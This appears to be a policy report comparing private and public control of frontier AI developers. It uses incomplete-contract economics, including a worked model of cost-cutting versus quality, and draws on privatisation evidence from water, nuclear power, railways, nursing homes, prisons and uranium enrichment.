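# Private and public control of frontier AI: effects on safety investment, prices and service quality

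## What control of frontier AI means and who holds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, uses the term for models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a system can stop qualifying once newer ones surpass it. Private companies train nearly all of these systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead, followed by Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

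A developer is an organisation that trains frontier AI. It gathers text and other data, rents or builds data centres full of specialised chips, and uses both to adjust the billions of numbers that make up a model. It then tests the model, adds safeguards (such as training it to refuse some requests or filtering its answers) and decides whether to release it. Most frontier developers sell access to their models but keep the models themselves. People subscribe to a chatbot, and businesses pay by the amount of text their software sends and receives. Other companies do much of the selling. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic took about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee.

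An AI developer's decisions affect many people who never buy anything from it. If a criminal uses a model to break into a power company, for example, households that never bought the model can lose electricity. Economists call harms and benefits to people outside a transaction externalities. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted by the Center for American Progress, sorts the risks into misuse, malfunction (including loss of control over a system) and systemic effects such as mass job losses, all of which can affect outsiders. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic, a private company, decided how much risk many outsiders would face when it gave the model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software.

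### Four sources of control

In this report, control means the power to decide what a developer builds, when it releases a model, to whom and under what safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly divides control into custody of the system, authority to release it, access to it and final decision rights, and argues that the word "nationalisation" obscures these distinctions. Control also has several sources, which different parties can hold.

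Residual control rights are the right to decide whatever contracts and laws leave open. For example, if a test before release reveals unforeseen behaviour that no contract mentions, whoever holds these rights decides whether to delay the release. Economists treat these rights as the core of ownership. Cash-flow rights are a claim on profits and may carry no say in decisions. Regulatory power is the state's ability to forbid, permit or inspect what a company does, whoever owns it. The last source of control is leverage, the influence of a customer or supplier that the developer can hardly do without.

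In early 2026, the Pentagon tried to use its leverage as a customer over Anthropic's limits on its model Claude. Anthropic had put Claude into classified government systems but refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would not accept a supplier's veto over uses it considered lawful. The administration has since fought in federal court to label the company a "supply chain risk".

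Suppliers of computing power have leverage too. According to the Cairo Review, public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud division alerted US officials to a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. The government restricted the model soon afterwards. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic, a reseller and a competitor. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that its cloud providers may put their own computing needs first.

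Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The filings show how widely the four sources of control can be spread among different holders. The equity figures below come from Lichtenberg and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026), and the division of votes comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

| Party | Share of the equity | Votes | Other means of control |
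| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven founders | 12.6% | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | Two of them are chief executive and president |
| Amazon | 14.6% | None | Supplies computing, resells Claude |
| Google | 13.4% | None | Supplies computing, resells Claude |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One special share | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| US government | None | None | Export controls, government purchasing |

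### Three cases that pull them apart

A state could own 5% of a developer without controlling it if the shares carried no vote. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated a similar idea, giving US sovereign funds 5% of the leading AI companies. A non-voting stake of that size in Anthropic would be worth $75 billion at the company's flotation price, but it would not entitle the state to delay a model. The federal corporate tax, at 21% of taxable profit, already gives the US government a larger claim on a profitable company's earnings, and people do not regard that tax as control.

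A non-voting stake might still change how the state behaves. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a government with shares in an AI company may investigate it less aggressively, and he proposes holding the shares in a separate fund, away from the ministry that regulates or buys from the company. He seems right about the direction of the effect, but its size is unknown. When a regulator's action hurts profits, tax revenue also falls, but slowly and without drawing attention, whereas a public fund's shares can fall on the day the action is announced. If the stake makes officials reluctant to use their existing regulatory powers, it could leave the state with less control than it had before.

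A government can restrict access to frontier AI models without owning them, as the US government did in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control directive on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter sent with it gave no details of the security concern. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Fortune (2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls. At the government's request, OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.6 to a limited preview from 26 June until the administration cleared a broad launch in July.

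The legal basis for all this is uncertain. The president's executive order of 2 June disclaimed mandatory licensing of models, and the law and security journal Just Security argued that the administration could not have created such a scheme without statutory authority. The Center for American Progress nevertheless calls the result licensing in practice. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's piece, noted on 13 October that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*).

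The government exercised residual control in June, however the courts would rule on it, by stopping a finished model when nobody had settled who could do so on these grounds. A state with a veto can prevent a release, but it cannot directly make a developer hire safety researchers, run a particular experiment or charge less. It can bargain for such things by delaying a launch. Some bargaining probably took place, since the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic on Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

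The remaining case is a company whose founders can outvote its shareholders, such as Anthropic. Its founders' single special share carries more votes than all the ordinary voting shares combined. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company's trust picks most of the directors. Residual control is therefore split between seven founders and a few trustees, and the investors with the largest cash-flow rights have none.

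That stops shareholders from voting down a decision to delay a model, but it doesn't reduce the company's spending commitments. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Founders who are free to hold back a model for a year must still find that money, most of it presumably from customers. "Private control" therefore covers both companies that answer to investors through votes and those that answer to them only because they need cash, and an argument about one kind may not hold for the other.

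### Three outcomes and how to measure them

**Safety investment** is the money, staff and computing power that a developer devotes to reducing harm from a system, and the delays it accepts for that purpose. An outsider with access to the accounts could measure the number of safety staff, the share of computing power used for safety work, or the weeks between a model's completion and its release. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and for longer if he was not satisfied by January. He added that no incident had prompted the delay.

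It is hard to say how much a company gives up by delaying training for six weeks, because that depends on what rivals do in the meantime. Nobody outside the company can check whether training would otherwise have started on time. Every measure of this kind also counts effort, which may not improve safety. Incident counts and outside tests help to assess how well a developer prevents common failures. They help much less with rare catastrophes, because a careless developer may go years without one.

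The list **price** for a given amount of text can mislead, because a newer model may use more text to finish the same job, or may finish a job at which the older one failed. A fairer measure is the cost of completing a fixed task to a fixed standard. The comparison should also account for subsidies. A private developer can sell below cost while its investors cover the loss, and a public one can do the same at the taxpayer's expense, so in both cases the price understates the full cost of the service.

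**Service quality** covers how well the system does its tasks, how fast and reliably it responds, how often it refuses legitimate requests, and who can get access. The June shutdown of Fable 5 left customers with no service, but the government considered it a safety measure. The same event can count as a gain on one outcome and a loss on another, so a single "performance" score for private or public control would hide most of what is in dispute.

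### Why "privatisation" fits only in part

Privatisation is the transfer of a public activity or asset to private owners or contractors. When a government sells a water company, researchers can compare the company's prices, leaks and accidents before and after the sale. They cannot make this comparison for frontier AI. Anthropic, for example, was founded by seven people in 2021 as a private company, with no state laboratory before it. The comparison is not possible in China either, where, according to the Cairo Review, frontier developers are private and quasi-private firms that the state steers through model registration, planning, procurement and the allocation of computing power.

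The word "privatization" fits some of the facts. Today's models draw on decades of publicly funded research, so private firms have turned public knowledge into private products. Governments also contract out public work when they use a private model to do it. In June 2026, for example, reports suggested that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. This is close to ordinary contracting-out of a public service, so the evidence on contracting-out is fairly directly relevant.

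Answering the wider question means comparing existing private developers with a public arrangement that has never existed. The comparison can easily be biased by assuming that a public developer would have none of the failures recorded at real companies, or that it would resemble the worst state enterprises. Evidence from water, rail or prisons can show how owners respond to incentives, but it applies to AI only where the incentives are the same.

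### The two arguments

The case for private control, in its barest form, runs:

1. Competition for customers forces developers to cut costs and prices and to improve what they sell.
2. A developer whose system causes an accident loses customers, reputation and share value, so it has its own reasons to invest in safety.
3. States manage fast-moving technical organisations worse than private owners do.
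4. Private control therefore brings lower prices and better service, without a serious loss of safety.

The case for public control runs:

1. Nobody can specify safety fully enough to write it into a contract or a rule and enforce it.
2. Developers do not bear the full harm that their systems cause.
3. Competition rewards whoever releases first, and so rewards haste.
4. Private owners therefore invest too little in safety, and a public body with residual control would invest more.

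The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* presents versions of both arguments. It summarises the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett's case for nationalising parts of the industry, which draws an analogy with nuclear technology, and replies that state ownership may bring safer AI but would very likely also bring slower and less capable AI. This concedes more on safety than the private argument above does. The article also raises an objection missing from both lists, that a state can restrict access to uranium, but code and know-how have already spread across borders, so taking over a few developers would leave other developers' models outside its control. Baig and Annett also cite the political power of a few firms and the public's claim to a share of the gains, reasons for public ownership that would hold even if it made no difference to safety, price or service.

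The two claims about accidents are compatible, because a developer can lose money from an accident and still find a socially worthwhile safeguard too expensive. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $1 billion in lost business and compensation. A safeguard that costs $20 million and lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $100 million to society but only $10 million to the developer, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. If it bore $3 billion of the damage, the safeguard would be worth $30 million to the developer, which would then buy it. The dispute is about how much of the harm the developer bears. For the largest accidents that share may be small, since a company cannot lose more than it has.

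The argument for public control also assumes, without listing it as a premise, that the public body would use its control for safety. A government that fears a foreign rival may be in as much of a hurry as any company. It may also use its control for worse purposes. The Center for American Progress, which wants Congress to regulate frontier AI, fears that a president could use secret powers over releases to favour political friends. The argument for private control depends on lasting competition, but an industry that requires computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars may not keep many competitors. Where competition does last, it lowers prices but also leads companies to launch sooner, so a policy that weakens it to allow more time for safety may have to give up some of the savings.

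## Why ownership matters when a contract cannot specify safety

The case for public control starts from the claim that nobody can specify safety fully enough to enforce it. If that were false, a government could write down the safety it wanted, pay or fine developers accordingly, and leave them in private hands. *Privatization, Information and Incentives* (Sappington and Stiglitz, 1987) sets out the conditions under which public ownership could not improve on this approach.

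In their set-up, a government auctions the right to produce something before anyone knows exactly what it will cost. The government promises to pay the winner whatever the output turns out to be worth to society. The winner keeps the difference between that value and the cost, so the most profitable choice is also the best one for society. Competition in the auction returns the expected profit to the government. If bidders expect to produce something worth $100 million for $70 million, they will bid up to $30 million for the right.

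The result holds only if there are several bidders who are equally well informed, do not mind risk and can pay in advance. The government must also be able to measure the output, know its value and keep its promise to pay.

AI safety does not meet most of these conditions, and the biggest problem is measurement. Lowering the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% is very valuable, but a developer could not prove in court that it had done so, because the most likely outcome at either level of risk is that no catastrophe happens. Only a handful of companies could bid, and each knows far more about its own methods than its rivals or the government do. A penalty equal to the damage could exceed everything a company owns. A government also would not reliably keep to its terms if a new danger appeared, as the sudden restriction of Fable 5 in June 2026 suggests, and few people would want it to.

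Ownership matters when a contract is incomplete, because the owner holds the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide what happens in situations the contract does not cover. A government also cannot see how carefully an engineer works, whether the engineer works for the government or a company. *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (Hart, 2003) argues that if this were the only problem, the government could get the same results from either engineer with the same detailed contract, so ownership would not matter.

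### A manager with two uses for effort

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built a model on this idea and applied it mainly to prisons. In the model, a government that wants a service can either employ a manager to run a public facility or contract with a manager who owns the facility. Either way, the two sides first agree on a basic service and a price, which for an employee is a wage.

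The manager then chooses how much effort to put into cutting costs, e, and into improving the service, i. Cutting costs saves c(e) but reduces the quality of the service by b(e), measured in money. Improving the service adds value of β(i) after the improvement's running costs. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1.

Both sides can see what the manager has done, but neither could prove it to a court. The contract is also vague enough that neither the cuts nor the improvements breach it. Such quality is non-contractible, meaning a buyer or regulator cannot specify and verify it well enough to enforce it. Once the manager has found a saving or an improvement, the two sides bargain over anything that needs consent from both and split the gain equally.

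In the conditions below, a prime (′) marks the effect of one more unit of effort, so c′ is the extra saving from one more unit of cost-cutting effort.

In **the best outcome**, the manager cuts costs until the last unit of effort, which costs 1, saves 1 more than the harm it does to quality (c′ − b′ = 1). The manager also improves the service until the last unit of effort adds 1 to its value (β′ = 1).

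**A private owner** puts effort into cutting costs until c′ = 1 and into improving quality until β′/2 = 1. The owner can cut costs without permission and keeps the whole saving, while the government bears the loss of quality, so b′ does not affect the owner's decision. An improvement earns the owner money only if the government agrees to pay for it, and the owner gets half its value in that bargain. The owner therefore cuts costs too much and invests too little in improving quality.

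A public employee chooses how much effort to put into cutting costs and improving the service so that (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 and (λ/2)β′ = 1. The harm to quality, b′, enters the first condition because the government must approve any cost cut. But the government can also give much of the employee's idea to a replacement. λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the idea's value that the government would lose without the person who had it. The two sides bargain over that share only, and the employee gets half of it. At λ = 1, nobody else could carry out the idea, and the employee has as much reason to improve the service as a private owner has. At lower values, the employee puts less effort into both cutting costs and improving the service.

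Costs are therefore always lower under private ownership, while quality may be higher or lower. The price agreed at the start does not appear in any of these conditions, so competitive bidding can pass the savings on to taxpayers, but the winner will still cut costs just as much and do as little to improve quality.

### A worked example

Suppose that c = 8√e, b = ke, β = 4√i and λ = 0.5. The number k sets how much harm each unit of cost-cutting effort does. A private owner sets c′ = 4/√e equal to 1 and so chooses e = 16, whatever k is. The same owner chooses i = 1. The public employee chooses e = 16/(4 + k)² and i = 0.25. With k = 0.9 the results are:

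| | Best outcome | Private owner | Public employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost-cutting effort, e | 4.4 | 16 | 0.7 |
| Saving, c(e) | 16.8 | 32 | 6.5 |
| Harm to quality, b(e) | 4.0 | 14.4 | 0.6 |
| Improvement effort, i | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Value of improvement, β(i) | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Net gain | 12.4 | 4.6 | 7.0 |

The net gain is the saving plus the improvement, minus the harm and both kinds of effort. The private owner saves five times as much as the employee but does so much harm that public ownership produces a larger net gain. Both arrangements fall well short of the best outcome.

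With k = 0.1, the net gain is 17.4 under private ownership and 8.5 under public ownership, while the best possible gain is 18.5. Quality also rises slightly more under private ownership (2.4 against 1.9), because the improvements outweigh the small harm from the cuts. The ranking reverses near k = 0.73.

The value of k above which public ownership does better depends heavily on λ. If the government could not replace the employee, public ownership would yield 10.4 at k = 0.9 and would beat private ownership for any k above about 0.41. Leading AI researchers are scarce, so a public developer might be closer to this case than a prison would be, provided that public pay rules let it reward them. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a reply to the 1997 model, disputes that public managers have weak incentives because they are easier to replace. It attributes those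 incentives to managers' lack of control rights and to softer budget constraints, meaning that they can expect more money when they overspend. On that account, hiring people who are hard to replace would not fix the weak incentives.

### Which safety measures a contract can specify

A contract or regulation can require a developer to run a specified test before releasing a model, and to withhold the model if it scores above a limit. The test might measure, for example, how much the model helps a beginner make a pathogen. The contract or regulation can also set security standards for the computers that hold the model and require inspections. An outsider can tell, at least roughly, whether the developer has complied.

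Care in training is much harder to specify. When an AI model behaves oddly in an experiment, a researcher can spend three weeks looking for the cause or dismiss the result as noise, and the paperwork may look equally good either way. In the economic model, skipping the investigation is a cost cut. It saves staff time, computing power and three weeks of delay, and the harm is whatever risk the investigation would have uncovered.

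Willingness to delay is just as difficult to put in a contract. A contract could have required the six-week minimum that Amodei announced for Anthropic's training delay, but it could hardly have specified what evidence should satisfy him before training starts. Rule-writers often respond to this problem by requiring a procedure. Hart and colleagues found that the accreditation standards for American prisons mostly require a written policy on each subject without specifying its content. A rule that every developer must have a safety policy would have the same weakness.

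Even partial rules can change the ranking, however. Suppose that tests and security standards halved the harm from cost-cutting in the worked example, from k = 0.9 to k = 0.45, at no cost. Private ownership would then yield 11.8 and public ownership 7.8. Hart and colleagues favour private production of weapons for similar reasons, because the buyer can specify how a weapon must perform and better designs matter a great deal.

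The halving may be optimistic for AI. A developer that has to pass a named test can train its model on similar questions, which improves the score but may not reduce the danger. The more weight a government puts on what it can measure, the more reason a developer has to move effort away from the rest. The 1997 model leaves this effect out, because in it effort on one activity does not make effort on the other harder.

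The better form of ownership also depends on whether AI safety comes more from avoiding bad cuts or from inventing better safeguards. In the model, public ownership removes the excessive cutting but weakens the incentive to invent. If improvements were worth three times as much (β = 12√i), private ownership would do better even at k = 0.9, by 28.6 to 21.0. A careful but uninventive public developer is therefore a concern if present methods will not control much more capable systems.

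### Where AI departs from the model

That calculation depends on a customer who pays for safety. In the model, the government is the only buyer, suffers when quality falls, and pays for improvements. Frontier AI has millions of buyers, and much of its possible harm is an externality.

For faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers or frequent outages, this difference favours private ownership. Hart and colleagues consider a market in which buyers can judge quality and many suppliers compete at every level of it. In such a market, a supplier that cuts quality must accept a lower price, and one that improves it can charge the full value of the improvement, so private owners choose the best outcome. AI customers can judge fairly well whether a model writes working software, but few suppliers compete at the frontier.

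Customers have little reason to pay for a lower chance that a stranger will use the same model to attack a hospital. The government can act on the stranger's behalf through regulation. The theory allows for this, since Hart treats the regulation of an electricity company as a contract governing the company's dealings with its customers. But regulators seldom pay a company for doing more than the rules require. If the private owner in the worked example earned nothing from improvements, it would make none, and its net gain at k = 0.9 would fall from 4.6 to 1.6. The ranking would then reverse near k = 0.52. In the version with more valuable improvements, the net gain would be 21.0 under public ownership and 1.6 under private ownership.

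So the private advantage in inventing safeguards depends on somebody buying them. A government could buy them through prizes or research contracts without owning a developer, but it would have to judge which safeguards are good, which brings back part of the measurement problem.

Hart and colleagues assume that an extra cost cut never does more damage than it saves, though they say the opposite case is easy to analyse. That case is quite possible for a developer that skips a check to release a week earlier. At k = 1.5, the private owner in the example still chooses e = 16 because the harm falls on others, and the net gain is −5, compared with 6.2 under public ownership. No real figure for k exists, and people who disagree about the chance of catastrophe will put it on different sides of the point where the better form of ownership changes.

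Ownership also affects how early a government can step in. Hart and colleagues imagine a private company that owns a country's nuclear weapons under an incomplete contract and could threaten to withhold them in an emergency unless the government paid a huge sum. A general on the public payroll might attempt the same, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. With a company, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, and by then it might be too late. A state that owned a frontier developer could likewise replace its head at the first sign of recklessness. The difference between public and private ownership is smaller in practice than in the model, because the US government suspended access to Fable 5 without showing any breach, though it could not choose who would run Anthropic afterwards.

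### Replies from the private side

A company that expects to sell for many years has a reason to avoid harmful cost cuts even when no contract forbids them, because it loses future business if customers find out. The 1997 model leaves this out because it covers a single contract. Reputation probably protects customers well against leaks of their private conversations, since they would hear about a leak quickly and could trace it to the developer. It protects them only weakly against a small rise in the chance of a disaster, because they cannot observe that rise.

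The same lack of information limits competition for government contracts. A government with several suppliers can drop one that does badly only if it can see which one did. Hart and colleagues add that a government can also switch between public managers, and that publicly owned organisations can compete with one another, so an argument for competition is not automatically an argument for private ownership.

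Non-profit status can weaken a supplier's motive for harmful cost-cutting without putting the supplier under state control. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, model a founder who takes payment first and then chooses a level of quality that no court can verify. Poor quality saves money but harms the founder's reputation or peace of mind. The founder of an ordinary company can keep the saving, while the founder of a non-profit can spend it only on perks such as better offices and longer holidays, which are worth less to the founder than cash.

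Suppose the first unit of quality costs $1 to provide, the second $2, the third $3 and so on, and that the founder minds each missing unit as much as losing $2, for reasons of reputation or conscience. The founder of an ordinary company provides two units. If a dollar inside a non-profit is worth only 50 cents to its founder, the $4 spent on the fourth unit is worth only $2 to the founder, who therefore provides four. Buyers expect the higher quality and pay more for it, so even a selfish founder may choose non-profit status when buyers care a lot about quality they cannot verify.

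Glaeser and Shleifer's argument for non-profits applies only partly to frontier AI. They conclude that very profitable firms are unlikely to be non-profits because their founders would give up too much cash, and a company that investors value at $1.5 trillion is an extreme case. In their model, the founder also gains from committing to non-profit status because the people whom low quality would hurt are buyers, employees or donors, who can reward the commitment. Outsiders whom unsafe AI could harm cannot reward a developer by paying higher prices. A founder who already cared about them would still find it easier to be careful in a non-profit, but would get no commercial advantage from it. The commitment also fails if the founder can later convert the organisation and take out the profits. A public benefit corporation, whose charter names a public purpose, does not weaken the profit motive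 as a non-profit does, because its shareholders may still receive the profits.

Andrei Shleifer, a co-author of the 1997 model, went further in *State versus Private Ownership* (1998). He argued that public ownership is likely to be better only where cutting costs seriously damages quality that no contract covers, innovation matters little, competition and consumer choice work badly, and reputation is weak. For harm to outsiders, frontier AI plausibly meets every condition except the one about innovation, which it clearly fails. People who want AI to advance more slowly might welcome less innovation in capabilities, but there would also be less innovation in safeguards.

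Shleifer also dropped the assumption that the government wants what is best for society. Politicians want votes, jobs for their supporters and sometimes money, and he argued that these aims strengthen the case for private ownership. Hart and colleagues had found effects in both directions. Politicians who reward supporters with public jobs will privatise too little, but those who take bribes will privatise too much, because a private owner can pay them from the contract's future profits, which a public manager without job security does not have.

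A public AI developer would give politicians influence over not only jobs but also who gets the most capable models and what safeguards those models have. The government could dismiss a reckless manager early, but it could use the same power to dismiss a careful one. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons because the government had no right to replace the people who refused. If the head of a public developer refused the same demands, the government could dismiss them, and their successor could remove the safeguards.

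## What privatisation did to safety, prices and service in other industries

The theory of incomplete contracts predicts that profit-seeking owners will do well where outsiders can check the quality that matters, and badly where they cannot. Other industries provide some evidence on this, but it is limited. In *"Profits before people"?*, Egan, Petticrew and colleagues (2007) searched 13,359 titles for studies of how privatisation had affected health and safety in developed countries since 1945, and found 11 with usable results. These gave no robust evidence that injuries had risen among workers or customers. The most robust study found more stress-related illness among employees after a privatisation that came with job cuts.

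Some of the better studies concern transfers between private owners rather than sales by the state. This is true of the US nuclear plants and most of the nursing homes discussed below, where the new owners had more to gain from raising output or cutting costs. These studies are only indirect evidence about public ownership, but they are closely relevant to AI developers, which are already private and differ in how much pressure they face from investors and customers.

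### Water, reactors and trains

In the 1990s Argentina privatised local water companies covering about 30% of its municipalities. *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2005) compared the change in child deaths in those municipalities with the change in those that kept their old suppliers. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affects both groups alike. Child mortality fell by 8% where private companies took over, and by 26% in the poorest areas. The drop came in deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases. Deaths from causes unrelated to water showed no link with ownership, so rising incomes or better hospitals in the privatising towns are unlikely to explain the drop.

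The municipalities were not randomly assigned to privatisation, so some hidden difference between them may remain. The poor state of the utilities beforehand is a bigger obstacle to applying the result elsewhere. The public utility in Buenos Aires, the largest to be privatised, had too many staff and a neglected network that did not reach many poor districts. The private operator's contract set targets for new connections, which a regulator can count. A private company can evidently turn around a failing utility under a contract with measurable targets, but the study is weak evidence for replacing a public utility that works.

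US nuclear plants resemble frontier AI more closely, because an accident could harm many people who never bought the electricity. Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned the reactors and charged prices that covered their costs plus a return on capital, so frequent outages cost them little. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which earned the market price for their electricity. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, linked deregulation and the mergers that came with it to a 10% rise in operating performance, mainly through shorter outages. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, also found an increase in output, using more years of data.

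Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested whether owners kept their reactors running by skipping repairs. She compared reactors that changed hands with those that stayed under price regulation, and measured fires, unplanned power changes that pointed to a malfunction, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. Safety improved on these measures after the sales, although the estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

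In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) suggests that output and safety could rise together because a plant loses income when a malfunction shuts down a reactor. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a 2,000-megawatt plant loses $120,000 in sales for every hour it stands idle and saves very little on fuel. Better maintenance can therefore pay for itself, even if the owner doesn't care about the safety of people nearby.

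The evidence that safety improved is weaker than the evidence that output did. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, redid the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the method and data. The effect became much smaller, and without 2008 and 2009 it was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) defended her work in the same journal, in *Comment*. Even Lei and Tsai's figures show no visible harm from the sales, which is a better result than critics of the sales had expected.

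Hausman acknowledges that these results don't measure the chance of a meltdown. She also thinks they depend on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, because limited liability leaves an owner with too little to lose from a catastrophe. She warns that they may not hold for a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has few future profits to protect.

Some Indian states got a similar improvement in reliability without privatising their coal plants, by moving them from integrated public utilities to separate state-owned generating companies. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) summarises research that found forced outages fell by 25% and the plants were available 10% more of the time. Part of the improvement that people credit to private ownership may therefore come from letting managers focus on one task and giving them the freedom to do it.

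Britain broke up British Rail, the state railway, into about 100 organisations, which it began to privatise in April 1994. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, examined almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003. Accident rates had fallen for 27 years under public ownership, so he projected that decline forward and compared it with the privatised railway's record. The privatised railway had fewer accidents than projected in every class. From 1994 to 2003 there were nine fatal collisions, derailments and overruns, against 10.8 expected. Only the number of deaths in these accidents was higher than expected, because the 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove killed 31 people.

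These numbers are so small that, within the margin of error, the true effect could have been as many as eight extra accidents. The evidence is firmer for accidents to individuals, such as people struck by trains, where Evans counted 209 against an expected 319. The comparison assumes that British Rail would have kept improving at its old pace, but new technology might have made it improve faster. Some support comes from Japan, which had 331 train accidents in the twenty years after it privatised its national railway in 1987, against an expected 452. Evans later drafted an international review that found no sign that railway restructuring had harmed safety, though it had few studies to draw on.

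British trains have since become safer still. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, records no fatal collision, derailment or overrun in the twelve years to 2019, a run that ended when a derailment at Carmont in Scotland killed three people in 2020. Private owners deserve only part of the credit. In 1999 the law began to require equipment that brakes a train approaching a red signal too fast. The equipment cost about £550 million and brought safety benefits worth about £99 million, so a company looking only at the return would not have bought it. Taxpayers probably bore most of the cost through subsidies. When the state owned the railway, it spent less on this kind of safety than it later required the private industry to spend. British Rail had planned a more thorough system, but a transport minister turned it down in 1995 as poor value.

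### Nursing homes, prisons and a broken rail

A patient recovering from surgery in a nursing home can hardly judge whether enough nurses are on duty at night. In *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and colleagues (2021) studied what happened when private equity firms bought American nursing homes. These firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually aim to sell them within a few years.

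A study of nursing homes bought by private equity followed the same homes before and after purchase. Because sicker patients might have chosen these homes, the study used the distance from each patient's address to the nearest one, which affects where people go but should not affect how ill they are. Short-term deaths among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, rose by 10%, or about 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. Nursing staff and compliance with care standards both declined, while more money went on interest, rent and fees to the new owners. The estimate of deaths could be wrong if distance is connected with health in some other way. The study also compares private equity mainly with ordinary private owners, so it shows the harm from a stronger profit motive rather than from private ownership as such.

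Deaths rose even though inspectors visited these homes and published ratings. An inspection every year or so can find a missing fire door, but it can easily miss a thinly staffed weekend. Understaffing that inspectors miss closely resembles the cost-cutting in the Hart, Shleifer and Vishny model.

Prison contracts can also fail by paying for something the buyer does not want. Mississippi paid private prisons for each occupied bed per day. Mukherjee (2021), in *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism*, used the staggered opening of private prison places to compare similar inmates. Those in private prisons served about 90 more days, equal to 4.8% of the average sentence, and were no less likely to reoffend. They were also more likely to receive conduct violations, which can delay release. Staff at private prisons might report misconduct more readily because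 the company profits from longer stays, or private prisons might be more disorderly. Either would be a failure of quality. The study covers only one state, and a different payment rule could have removed the incentive to keep inmates longer.

The British railway's worst failure was in the condition of its track, which passengers could not see. Railtrack, which the government had floated on the stock market in 1996, owned the rails but hired contractors to maintain and replace them. Engineers had known for more than a year about cracks in a rail near Hatfield, north of London. A replacement had arrived, but nobody had fitted it. On 17 October 2000 the old rail broke into pieces under an express train, killing four people and injuring more than seventy.

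Railtrack then found that it did not know how many other rails were in the same state. It imposed more than a thousand speed restrictions, which disrupted services for months, and the cost helped to ruin the company. The government put it into administration in October 2001, and Network Rail, which has no shareholders, took over the track a year later. The break-up of British Rail was at least as much to blame as the profit motive, since the failure was largely one of communication between Railtrack and its contractors. *Privatization and Multi-Fatality Disasters* reports adverse effects on British rail safety but leaves it unclear whether privatisation alone caused them.

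The Hatfield crash is consistent with Evans's figures, but it shows how much risk accident figures can miss. Broken rails became more common in the late 1990s while fatal accidents continued to fall, so anyone judging Railtrack by its accidents in the summer of 2000 would have thought it a success.

### The sale of the US Enrichment Corporation

Uranium enrichment is the clearest case of a government selling a dangerous capability to investors. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Enrichment raises that share to the 3% to 5% that most nuclear power stations need, or to the around 90% needed for bombs, and similar equipment can do both. In 1993 a new government-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), took over operation of the country's two enrichment plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. The government sold USEC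 on the stock market in July 1998. The sale and related payments brought the Treasury about $1.9 billion. The government kept ownership of the plants and leased them to USEC.

USEC was also the government's agent for a deal that mattered more to national security than anything in its plants. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over twenty years. Russia would first dilute the uranium to reactor grade, and USEC would buy it and resell it to power companies. The US government wanted the material out of a country where unpaid guards might lose or sell it.

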